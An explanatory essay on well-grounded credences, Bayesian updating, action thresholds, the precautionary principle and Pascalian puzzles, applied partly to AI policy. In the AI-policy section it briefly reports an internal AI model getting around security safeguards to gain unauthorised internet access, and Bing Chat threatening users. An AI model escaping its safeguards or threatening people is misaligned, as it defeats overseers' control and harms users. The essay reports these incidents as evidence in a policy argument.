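# Well-grounded subjective probabilities and action on catastrophic risk without scientific certainty

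## Credence, chance and scientific certainty

A subjective probability, or credence, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that a person or group holds on given evidence. People who study catastrophic risk (possible events that would kill a large share of humanity or do comparable lasting harm) rely heavily on credences, because many such events have never happened, so their frequency can't be estimated from past cases. Critics argue that a number that rests on judgement is too weak a basis for costly action, at least until science has settled the matter. The dispute belongs partly to epistemology, the study of what makes a belief reasonable, and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose reasonably when the outcome is uncertain.

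People also act without certainty in much smaller decisions. Suppose an engineer scans a girder of an old road bridge with ultrasound and gets an ambiguous echo. It could come from a crack deep in the steel or from a harmless flaw dating from the girder's manufacture. A definite answer will take a week, and she can't estimate the risk from past collapses of this bridge because it has never collapsed. She closes it that evening. The detour takes each driver an extra twenty minutes, but few of them would say that she should have waited for proof.

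### Frequency, chance and credence

"Probability" can mean a frequency, a chance or a credence. A frequency is how often something has been observed, such as a serious crack in one in a hundred of the girders of a given age and design that engineers have cut open. A chance is a property of a physical process and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A radium atom, for example, has a one-half chance of decaying within 1,600 years. A credence is a person's confidence that something is true, such as an engineer's 9 per cent confidence that a particular girder has a serious crack. The girder is already either cracked or not, so the 9 per cent describes her information rather than any randomness in the steel.

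Relying only on frequencies, as some people prefer, creates problems that Alan Hájek describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). If probability is frequency, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and a coin never tossed has no probability of heads at all. A frequency also depends on a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it, and any single case belongs to many such classes. Hájek's example is his own probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and each class presumably has a different survival rate.

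Richard von Mises, who built a rigorous frequency theory in the twentieth century, accepted that his theory gave "probability of death" no meaning for a single person. A critic who calls the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe meaningless takes roughly the same position. But von Mises defined probability over infinite sequences of trials, so, as Hájek points out, "probability of death" has no meaning for a million people either, or for any finite number. Under that definition, a life insurer couldn't use the phrase.

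Frequencies and chances matter as evidence for credences. According to the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who knows that the chance of an outcome is x, and knows nothing else that bears on the outcome, should have credence x in it. For example, the principle does not apply to someone who has already seen a coin land heads. When neither a chance nor a good frequency is available, the credence has to rest on something else, such as physical reasoning or partly similar cases.

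Three people did most to turn degrees of belief into a quantity one can calculate with. Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, treated belief as a basis of action and showed how to recover its strength from preferences. Suppose a person is indifferent between having A for sure and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if it is false. Write u for how much she values each. Then her credence in X is

(u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

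If B is worth 100 to her, C is worth nothing and A is worth 30, her credence in X is 0.3.

Bruno de Finetti, who reached similar ideas independently in Italy, defined a person's probability for an event as the price p at which she would swap a dollar payable if the event happens for p dollars in hand. He also supplied the idea of exchangeability. A person treats a series of cases as exchangeable if only the number of successes matters to her, not their order. If she also starts with an open mind about the underlying rate, her credence will move towards the observed frequency as cases come in. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey*, credits this step with closing the gap between frequency and degree of belief.

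In 1954, Leonard Savage derived a scale of value and a single probability function from axioms about rational preference. In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat every uncertainty as ordinary probability, whether it concerns Donald Trump's re-election or the toss of a fair coin. Some people reject an axiom because they think that thin evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Savage himself did not rest everything on the axioms. In the preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he said he wanted to add less formal arguments to them, though he still thought personal probability was the best approach anyone had found.

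### Coherence and updating

Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms. No credence can be below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that one of several mutually exclusive alternatives is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a bridge reopens by Friday, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. She loses because her credences, 0.6 and 0.6, sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Two theorems together show that people who bet at the prices their credences imply are open to a sure loss of this kind if and only if their credences violate the axioms.

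Betting is an awkward way to measure beliefs about catastrophe, because the catastrophe can prevent the winner from collecting. Hájek describes a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. One reply is to measure a person's belief by the price she regards as fair for a bet, whether or not she would ever make it.

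Another reply does not involve money. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. Accuracy can be measured with a scoring rule, a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. One such rule penalises each of the ticket buyer's credences by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Her penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether the bridge reopens or not. Had she given each claim 0.5, her penalty would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so she could have improved her accuracy without learning anything about the bridge.

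Most people who work with credences add a rule for learning: on becoming certain of some evidence E, move your credence in a hypothesis H to what it previously was conditional on E. Bayes' theorem gives the arithmetic, and it is easiest in odds:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, from before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. (The proof takes one line. Each term on the left is a joint probability divided by P(E), and P(E) cancels.)

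Suppose the prior odds that the girder is cracked are 1 to 99, and that cracked girders give this sort of echo ten times as often as sound ones. The echo raises the odds to 10 to 99, or 10 chances in 109, which is about 9 per cent. Equivalently, among 1,000 such girders, 10 are cracked and 990 are sound. If the echo appears in 80 per cent of the cracked ones and 8 per cent of the sound ones, it appears in 8 cracked girders and about 79 sound ones, so about 9 per cent of the girders with the echo are cracked.

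A second scan with the same ratio would bring the odds to 100 to 99, about even, but only if its errors are independent of the first scan's. If the same worn probe produced both echoes, the second echo adds almost no evidence.

The result also depends on the prior odds, which the theorem does not determine. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the same echo gives a probability of 53 per cent, and with odds of 1 to 999 it gives 1 per cent.

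### What makes a credence well-grounded

So coherence is easy to achieve. A man could be 97 per cent sure that the bridge will fall tonight because he dreamt it. As long as he is 3 per cent sure that it won't and would update correctly on any scan, nobody could make a Dutch book against him. In Hájek's more extreme example, the orthodox rules permit a person to be certain that the sentence she is reading rules the universe. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti, who think that de Finetti's slogan "probability does not exist" encouraged the suspicion that in subjectivism "anything goes". They say that physicists and forensic scientists in particular share this suspicion.

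The suspicion is fair if coherence is the only test. But we can also ask whether a credence is grounded in the evidence and whether it turned out to be accurate, and a credence can pass one of these tests while failing the other. If the bridge does fall tonight, the dreamer's 97 per cent will have been closer to the truth than the engineer's estimate, but nobody should consult him about the next bridge. We can judge a method by its accuracy mainly over many forecasts, where we can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Good grounds don't guarantee coherence either. A careful inspector might document a 5 per cent probability of collapse under heavy lorries and, on another page, a 3 per cent probability of collapse from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

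Nobody can wait for a track record before judging the probability of a single unprecedented event, so the probability has to be judged mainly by the grounds for it. The forum post *Ways of describing the “trustworthiness” of probabilities* collects many of the terms people use for this quality. It quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser, who calls it a probability's "epistemic credentials" and, for credences, asks whether the degrees of belief are well-grounded. Roser notes that writers mean different things by high credentials. Some want a probability that can be calculated or reliably estimated, some want one precise number instead of a range, and others want knowledge of the probability.

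A credence is well-grounded when reasons that another person can inspect and test connect it to evidence. The standards above are all either too strict or slightly different from this. The engineer's credence of 9 per cent is well-grounded because a colleague can look up the inspections behind the prior of one in a hundred, and can check the factor of ten by running the scanner over girders of known condition. If the colleague reads the records differently and arrives at 12 per cent, both credences may be well-grounded. The dreamer's credence is not, because the dreamer has no reasons that someone else could inspect or test. This definition does not depend on whether a body of evidence ever supports exactly one credence, which philosophers dispute. Timothy Williamson holds that a hypothesis has a probability on present evidence, whatever anyone believes. Ramsey said that he could not perceive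 the logical relations of probability on which an earlier version of that view relied.

A useful check on a probability is to ask why it isn't half or double. Another writer in the same collection imagines an atheist, Kyle, who puts the probability of an all-powerful god at 2 per cent. Kyle would almost certainly have no clear answer if asked why it isn't 4 per cent or 0.5 per cent, whereas the engineer could answer the same kind of question clearly.

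A credence can be well-grounded without resting on a lot of evidence. Amanda Askell compares two coins, one tested in a million tosses and one never tossed. A credence of 0.5 in heads is reasonable for both, but ten heads in a row should shift the credence about the untested coin a good deal and the other hardly at all. Askell calls the credence about the tested coin more resilient. The credence about the untested coin is fragile, but it still has grounds that anyone can examine, namely that most coins are close to fair and there is no reason to think this one is different.

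A single number cannot express both a probability and the state of the evidence behind it, so risk analysts advise stating the two separately. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, summarise the practice as giving the probability, then describing the knowledge behind it and grading that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. They add that a weak grade does not mean the assessor did poor work, because sound, open work on scarce data can be better than work on rich data that hides its assumptions.

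The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also reports probability and confidence separately. In a seminar on climate policy, Brian Hill showed its findings on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Warming is "likely" to be between 2.5 and 4°C, with high confidence, and "very likely" to be below 5°C, with medium confidence. The second claim can have a higher probability but lower confidence because the two are different things.

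### Senses of "scientific certainty"

Someone who says there is no scientific certainty about a danger could mean several things. In the strictest sense, they mean that nobody has logically proved the danger exists. Logical proof belongs to mathematics and gives certainty relative to premises. Nobody has such a proof for any claim about steel or climate, including the claim that a given bridge is safe.

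A statistically significant result is much weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Researchers usually call a result significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect, but this does not make the effect 95 per cent probable. If a study reaches significance 80 per cent of the time when the effect is real and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 16. It raises prior odds of 1 to 99 only to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14 per cent.

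With catastrophes, the opposite mistake is more dangerous. This is to treat "no significant evidence of harm" as good evidence of safety. If a study has only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a real hazard at the 5 per cent significance level, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and so barely lowers the odds of a hazard.

Certainty about a mechanism is different again. A mechanism is a chain of causes that could lead to a catastrophe, and each link can be tested separately. Engineers know very well how repeated loading drives a crack through steel until a girder fails, but they may have no idea whether a particular girder has begun to crack. Conversely, doctors were sure that aspirin relieves pain long before anyone knew how.

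Most people in policy debates use "scientific certainty" to mean expert consensus, in which the relevant experts regard a claim as established and no longer in serious doubt. Governments probably meant the same by "full scientific certainty" in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The claim that experts agree on may be about the probability of an event rather than whether it will happen. Physicists are certain of radium's half-life, for example, but cannot tell when a particular atom will decay. *The Idea of Precaution*, an essay on the ethics of regulating biotechnology, also distinguishes knowing that damage will occur from knowing the statistical probability that it will. If experts agree completely that a harm has a 10 per cent probability, it is true but quite misleading to report that science is not certain the harm will happen.

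The engineer also isn't certain either that the girder has a crack or that it is sound. The phrase "no scientific certainty" would fit equally well whether her credence in a crack was 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

### Two questions

People who argue over whether to act on an uncertain danger often confuse how well grounded its probability is with how well grounded that probability must be before one acts on it.

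A traditional distinction reserves "risk" for cases where we have probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where we don't, with different rules of choice for each. Roser doubts that the distinction matters in practice. The IPCC's third assessment report gave a range for future temperatures without a probability of staying inside it, and the fourth report supplied one. Roser finds it implausible that the probability didn't exist until the fourth report. More likely, it already existed as something like a hunch, and its credentials improved. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises his conclusion that when probabilities with poor credentials are the best available, our decision principles should use them. That seems right, since ignoring the best available estimate means acting on a worse one or on none, but it doesn't settle how much to spend in response to a poorly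 supported probability of 9 per cent.

*The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* reports that Martin Peterson recasts the precautionary principle (roughly, that policymakers should guard against harm even when the science is uncertain) as a rule about what to believe, with a preference for false positives. Building caution into beliefs is a problem because other people also need the original probability. If the engineer rounds a 9 per cent probability of a crack up to "there is a crack", the crew loses information it needs to decide which of six suspect bridges to open up first. She can instead keep the 9 per cent estimate and be cautious in how she acts on it.

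How cautious to be depends on the stakes. The action threshold is the probability above which a precaution is expected to do more good than harm. It is very low when the precaution is a week's detour and the danger is a possible collapse. The same 9 per cent probability, based on the same records, would be far too low to convict a contractor of hiding the crack.

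## When a possible catastrophe justifies action

The usual argument for acting on an unproven danger has three premises. First, a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. Second, a precaution that costs C would remove a fraction r of that probability. Third, people should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

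If nobody takes the precaution, the expected loss is pL. If someone takes it, the expected loss is C + (1 − r)pL. So the precaution is worth taking when

p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose a precaution costs 1 billion dollars and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do 10 trillion dollars of damage. The threshold is 1 billion divided by 5 trillion, or 1 in 5,000. Someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 should pay for the precaution, since it prevents an expected 5 billion dollars of damage. At a probability of 1 in 20,000, the precaution is not worth buying because it prevents only 250 million dollars of expected damage, which is less than it costs.

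The formula does not require scientific certainty. Requiring 95 per cent certainty before acting would be correct here only if the precaution cost 4.75 trillion dollars. Many disagreements about p also do not change the decision. For example, an expert who estimates p at 1 in 100 and one who estimates it at 1 in 1,000 should both pay for the precaution.

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait and learn more. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and a year of free research would settle whether the danger is real. Acting now has an expected cost of 6 billion dollars, 1 billion for the precaution and 5 billion for the remaining risk. If a tenth of the risk falls within that year, it's better to wait, at an expected cost of about 5.5 billion, because the research will almost certainly make the precaution unnecessary. If a third of the risk falls within the year, waiting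 has an expected cost of about 6.7 billion, so it's better to act at once. The break-even point is a fifth. Real research seldom settles a question in a year, which makes waiting less attractive than in this example. But someone who wants more evidence before spending a billion dollars isn't necessarily making a mistake.

### How much a precaution achieves

People argue at length about p but tend to take r for granted, though r matters just as much. If the billion-dollar precaution removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the threshold would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100. If it had one chance in ten of halving the risk and otherwise did nothing, r would be 5 per cent and the threshold 1 in 500.

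A recent case from artificial intelligence, where experts disagree widely about p, shows how hard r can be to estimate. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The main purpose of the delay was to gain time to improve the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful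 models in September, but only after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. If both companies had followed a rule of waiting for something to go wrong, only OpenAI would have delayed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then modeled the effect of Anthropic's delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Most of Anthropic's progress would continue during the six weeks because its other research would continue.

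Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors. If the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A short wait before using each new model can therefore delay AI progress more than a longer postponement of a single training run.

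These figures all measure time, whereas r is a fraction of risk. If the security team fixes a serious weakness during the six weeks, the delay could remove a good deal of risk while postponing almost nothing, unless the team would have fixed it anyway, in which case the delay removes very little. Someone therefore still has to estimate what the extra days are worth.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objects to treating AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the probability depends on how developers build and test their systems. That's a fair objection to quoting a single p as though nobody could change it, but it doesn't affect the formula, where p is the probability of catastrophe if people do everything they are otherwise likely to do except take this precaution.

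### Who decides how sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making decisions of this kind themselves. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner claimed that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should require much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

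Rudner argued that scientists would still make value judgements if they only reported how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. To report that the probability is p, he said, is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, and accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake may be minor in one and disastrous in another, so a scientist can't make a single judgement of how bad a mistake would be. For example, the bridge engineer would have to accept that the girder was cracked in order to close the road, but reject the same hypothesis if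 a court asked whether the contractor had hidden a crack.

Jeffrey seems to have the stronger argument. Someone can have a credence of 9 per cent without also accepting a hypothesis about that credence, just as she can be in pain without first concluding that she is. His division of labour also suits the threshold formula. Scientists and engineers estimate p and r, while the people who would bear the loss have a say in L.

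The division is less clean in practice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These advisers have to communicate in an agreed form, which can force them to make a choice. The IPCC, for example, uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66 per cent. An author whose judgement wavers between 60 and 70 per cent must decide whether to use the word, and can hardly avoid considering which error would be worse.

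When a scientific body reports "no established danger", its members have already decided, perhaps by habit, how much proof to require. A policymaker who needs to compare the probability of catastrophe, p, with a threshold should ask them for their estimate of p.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have written a version of this reasoning into international agreements. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

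This principle is narrower than its admirers and critics often suggest, because it applies only to serious or irreversible damage and only to cost-effective measures. A government that follows it therefore still has to consider L, C and r. The principle rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but a government can still object that the measure wouldn't work or that the threat is too improbable. It also doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to establish a threat. Most defenders of precaution require a "real possibility" of harm, which depends largely on whether anyone can describe a credible mechanism.

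Other formulations are stronger. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They did not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. European Union law falls in between. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of international law and AI, cites a ruling in which the EU's General Court gave the protection of health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. It also cites the European Commission's view that judging whether a measure is proportionate takes more than an economic cost-benefit analysis. Regulators still have to decide how much economic loss to accept for a given level of protection.

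In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied precaution to climate change, in an advisory opinion that a group of small island states had requested. The judges held that greenhouse gases count as marine pollution and that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it. They said science is crucial in deciding which measures are necessary but is not the only consideration, and that states must take a precautionary approach where certainty is lacking. The Law of the Sea Convention does not mention a precautionary approach, but the judges found it implicit in the convention's definition of pollution, which covers substances that are likely to cause harm as well as those that have already caused it.

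The judges clearly rejected the demand for certainty, but their opinion is a weak test of how far precaution can extend. They took the IPCC's reports as the best available science, and those reports leave very little doubt about the main point, that emissions are warming and acidifying the sea. A court would face a much harder case if the probability of harm were 1 in 1,000.

### Precautions that carry risks

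The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might do serious harm, is paralysing because it forbids both a risky activity and the regulation meant to prevent it. Delaying a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Germany's closure of nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident removed a small risk of a disaster, but coal plants replaced much of the electricity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

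The threshold formula can include the risk that a precaution itself causes harm. If a precaution has a probability q of causing a new loss M, it is worth taking when rpL exceeds C + qM. Suppose the billion-dollar precaution also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a 10-trillion-dollar disaster. That would add 1 billion dollars to its expected cost and double the threshold to 1 in 2,500.

Sunstein's objection therefore defeats the Wingspread version, read literally, but not Principle 15, since a measure that creates as much danger as it removes is hardly cost-effective. The philosopher Daniel Steel similarly argues that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also condemn it when applied to the precaution's side effects.

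Sunstein still supports precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can assign. He proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which regulators pay special attention to the worst outcomes and choose the methods that cost least. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies this principle to AI and concludes that the severity of the worst case would justify regulation without conclusive evidence of the threat. Severity determines only L, though. It gives regulators a strong reason to take cheap measures, but to justify expensive ones they would still need some idea of whether the probability of the worst case is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

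Another way to give extra weight to the worst outcomes is to change the premise that expected loss should decide. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), holds that a reasonable person may care about the spread of a gamble's outcomes as well as their average. She values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight w(q), where q is the probability of doing at least as well as that better outcome. The weight equals q for someone who minimises expected loss and is lower, for example q², for someone who is risk-averse.

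If a person with that weighting faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, her probability of escaping it is 0.999, but she gives escape a weight of 0.998. That leaves a weight of 0.002 for the catastrophe, twice its probability. In the example with the billion-dollar precaution, her threshold for taking the precaution falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

Risk aversion of this kind can also count against precaution. It doubles the weight of any small catastrophic risk that the precaution creates, so Sunstein's objection applies to Buchak's view too. If catastrophe were almost certain and a precaution had only an even chance of preventing it, the same person would give that chance a weight of a quarter, and would pay less for it than someone who went by expected loss. Buchak's theory also breaks one of Savage's axioms, and she has pointed out that people who follow it will sometimes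 turn down free information. Some philosophers regard that as a refutation. At the least, a policymaker who wants a lower threshold because of risk aversion should say so openly rather than adjust p.

### Demands for more evidence

The dispute over how much evidence regulation needs is especially sharp in AI policy. In September 2024, during the debate over a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence. They warned that major legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't clearly understand the risks. They also wanted researchers to study AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

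Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that if regulators set the standard of evidence too high, they will systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure in a laboratory than others. A record of success can be misleading when a failure would be unprecedented. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings.

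They also argue from history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign of denial and later broke with the company. He came to think that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

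This is good evidence that industries make such demands in bad faith. It's weaker evidence that the demands are usually wrong, since we remember the tobacco and fossil fuel cases because the danger was real. To know how often "wait for more evidence" is bad advice, we'd also need to count the cases in which an industry said it and the alarm proved false. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who signed the call for evidence-based policy had company affiliations that it did not list. That's a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

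Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules, since many of these rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen aims, including registering the largest models with a government, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

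They reply to the objection that all this would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already publicly promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. They also respond to the fear that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. In their view, this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

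Process rules tend to be cheap, but a low cost alone doesn't justify them. A reporting rule that costs 10 million dollars and removes half of 1 per cent of the risk has a threshold of 1 in 5,000, the same as the billion-dollar precaution that halves the risk. Reports reduce risk only if somebody reads them and acts. The stronger argument for such rules is that they help regulators decide whether to adopt expensive measures. As the example of waiting a year showed, good information can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars when the alternative is to spend a billion on a danger that may not exist.

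The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also favour more transparency and early-warning systems, say that a registry of capable models might help, and propose a blueprint that would match policies in advance to the evidence that would trigger them. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as evidence. If only observed harm counts, nobody can have evidence of an unprecedented catastrophe until it happens. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience, which is a more sensible standard for such dangers. Bommasani and colleagues are right that a burdensome restriction needs better evidence than a less burdensome one, because its threshold is higher. But it doesn't need proof, and their point is no reason to delay gathering evidence in ways that impose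 little burden.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If L is large enough, C/(rL) becomes so small that almost any fear justifies almost any expense. Many people take this as a sign that something is wrong with minimising expected loss.

The oldest example is the wager of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. If God exists, a believer gains infinite happiness, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so belief is worth any finite sacrifice. But the same reasoning supports belief in a rival god, or in one who rewards only atheists. Hájek adds that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has infinite expected value, as does any other action that might lead to belief. These options all have infinite expected value, so we can't use expected value to choose between them.

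Finite stakes can cause similar trouble. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which builds on an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this, so the promise is worth an expected 100 happy days, far more than the money in the wallet. If Pascal were more sceptical, the mugger could promise more.

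In a 2009 paper, the economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate economics. His main result, which he called the dismal theorem, depends on how quickly probabilities shrink as losses grow. Suppose a loss of 1 trillion dollars has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 10 trillion 1 in 100, a loss of 100 trillion 1 in 1,000, and so on. Each step adds another 100 billion dollars to the expected loss, and if the steps never end, the total is infinite. If the probability falls a hundredfold at each step instead, the steps add 100 billion, 10 billion, 1 billion and so on, and the total stays below 112 billion. Statisticians say the first distribution has a fat tail.

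Weitzman argued that our uncertainty about extreme warming has a fat tail, because limited data can't rule out very high values. He combined this with a standard assumption that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, there is no upper limit on how much people today should give up to secure a little extra consumption in the future. Weitzman knew that nobody would pay an unlimited amount, so he limited how bad the outcome could be, and the answer then depended heavily on the limit he chose.

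William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He rejected the second condition because it would also commit society to unlimited spending against a tiny chance of any event that could reduce consumption to nothing. He also tried extreme assumptions in his own model of the climate and the economy. Disaster followed only when high sensitivity to carbon dioxide was combined with very steep damages and a failure to cut emissions as the danger became clear. Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions, but Weitzman's more modest point still holds. With a fat tail, the worst few per cent of outcomes can account for most of the expected loss, and an analysis that uses only the best estimate will leave out that loss.

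Some philosophers would solve all these problems by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day, a risk such a man does not worry about. Bradley Monton more recently suggested a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself. These differ by a factor of 200 billion, and it's hard to see what evidence could show that either is correct.

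Ignoring small probabilities also makes decisions depend on how people divide up a risk. Suppose officials ignore any risk below Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, and a dam has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing this year. Officials who plan by the year will reinforce it, but those who plan by the month will see a risk of about 1 in 24,000 and do nothing. A similar problem arises when many people each create a small risk. If 100,000 factories each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of a deadly explosion and every owner ignores it, about five can be expected to explode. Officials could apply the cut-off to the total risk instead, but then they would need a rule for which risks to add together.

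Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three implausible implications. Their argument starts with a large guaranteed benefit, then repeatedly makes the benefit slightly less likely but vastly larger. If every step is an improvement, a minute chance of an enormous benefit is better than the large guaranteed one, and the victim should give the mugger the wallet. If some step is not an improvement, then at that point no increase in the benefit, however great, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability. The only alternative is to deny that when A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

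### Why 1 in 1,000 is different

Nobody has to solve these puzzles before acting on a risk of 1 in 1,000. That is about the probability of getting ten heads in a row with a fair coin, and even Buffon would not have ignored a danger that likely. People act on such probabilities all the time. The British Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death as roughly the most that any worker should have to bear. The Dutch built the sea defences of their most populous region to withstand a storm expected only once every 10,000 years.

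The stakes don't need to be astronomical either. If the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, a billion-dollar precaution that halves the risk is worth taking if the catastrophe would cost more than 2 trillion dollars, which is less than a tenth of what the United States produces in a year. The mugger can always answer a sceptic's doubts by inventing a bigger reward, but an asteroid or a nuclear war can kill at most everyone alive. Evidence can also raise or lower a probability of 1 in 1,000 enough to matter. Nobody knows what evidence would show that the chance of the mugger delivering the reward was 1 in 10 quadrillion rather than a thousand times less.

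A very large L is one of two things that can bring the Pascalian problem back. If we value each of 8 billion lives at 10 million dollars, roughly as American regulators do, the threshold for the same precaution against human extinction falls to 1 in 40 million. It falls much further if we also count people who might live in future. We should be suspicious of an argument that works only at such low thresholds, because a credence is rarely well-grounded enough for us to distinguish 1 in 40 million from zero.

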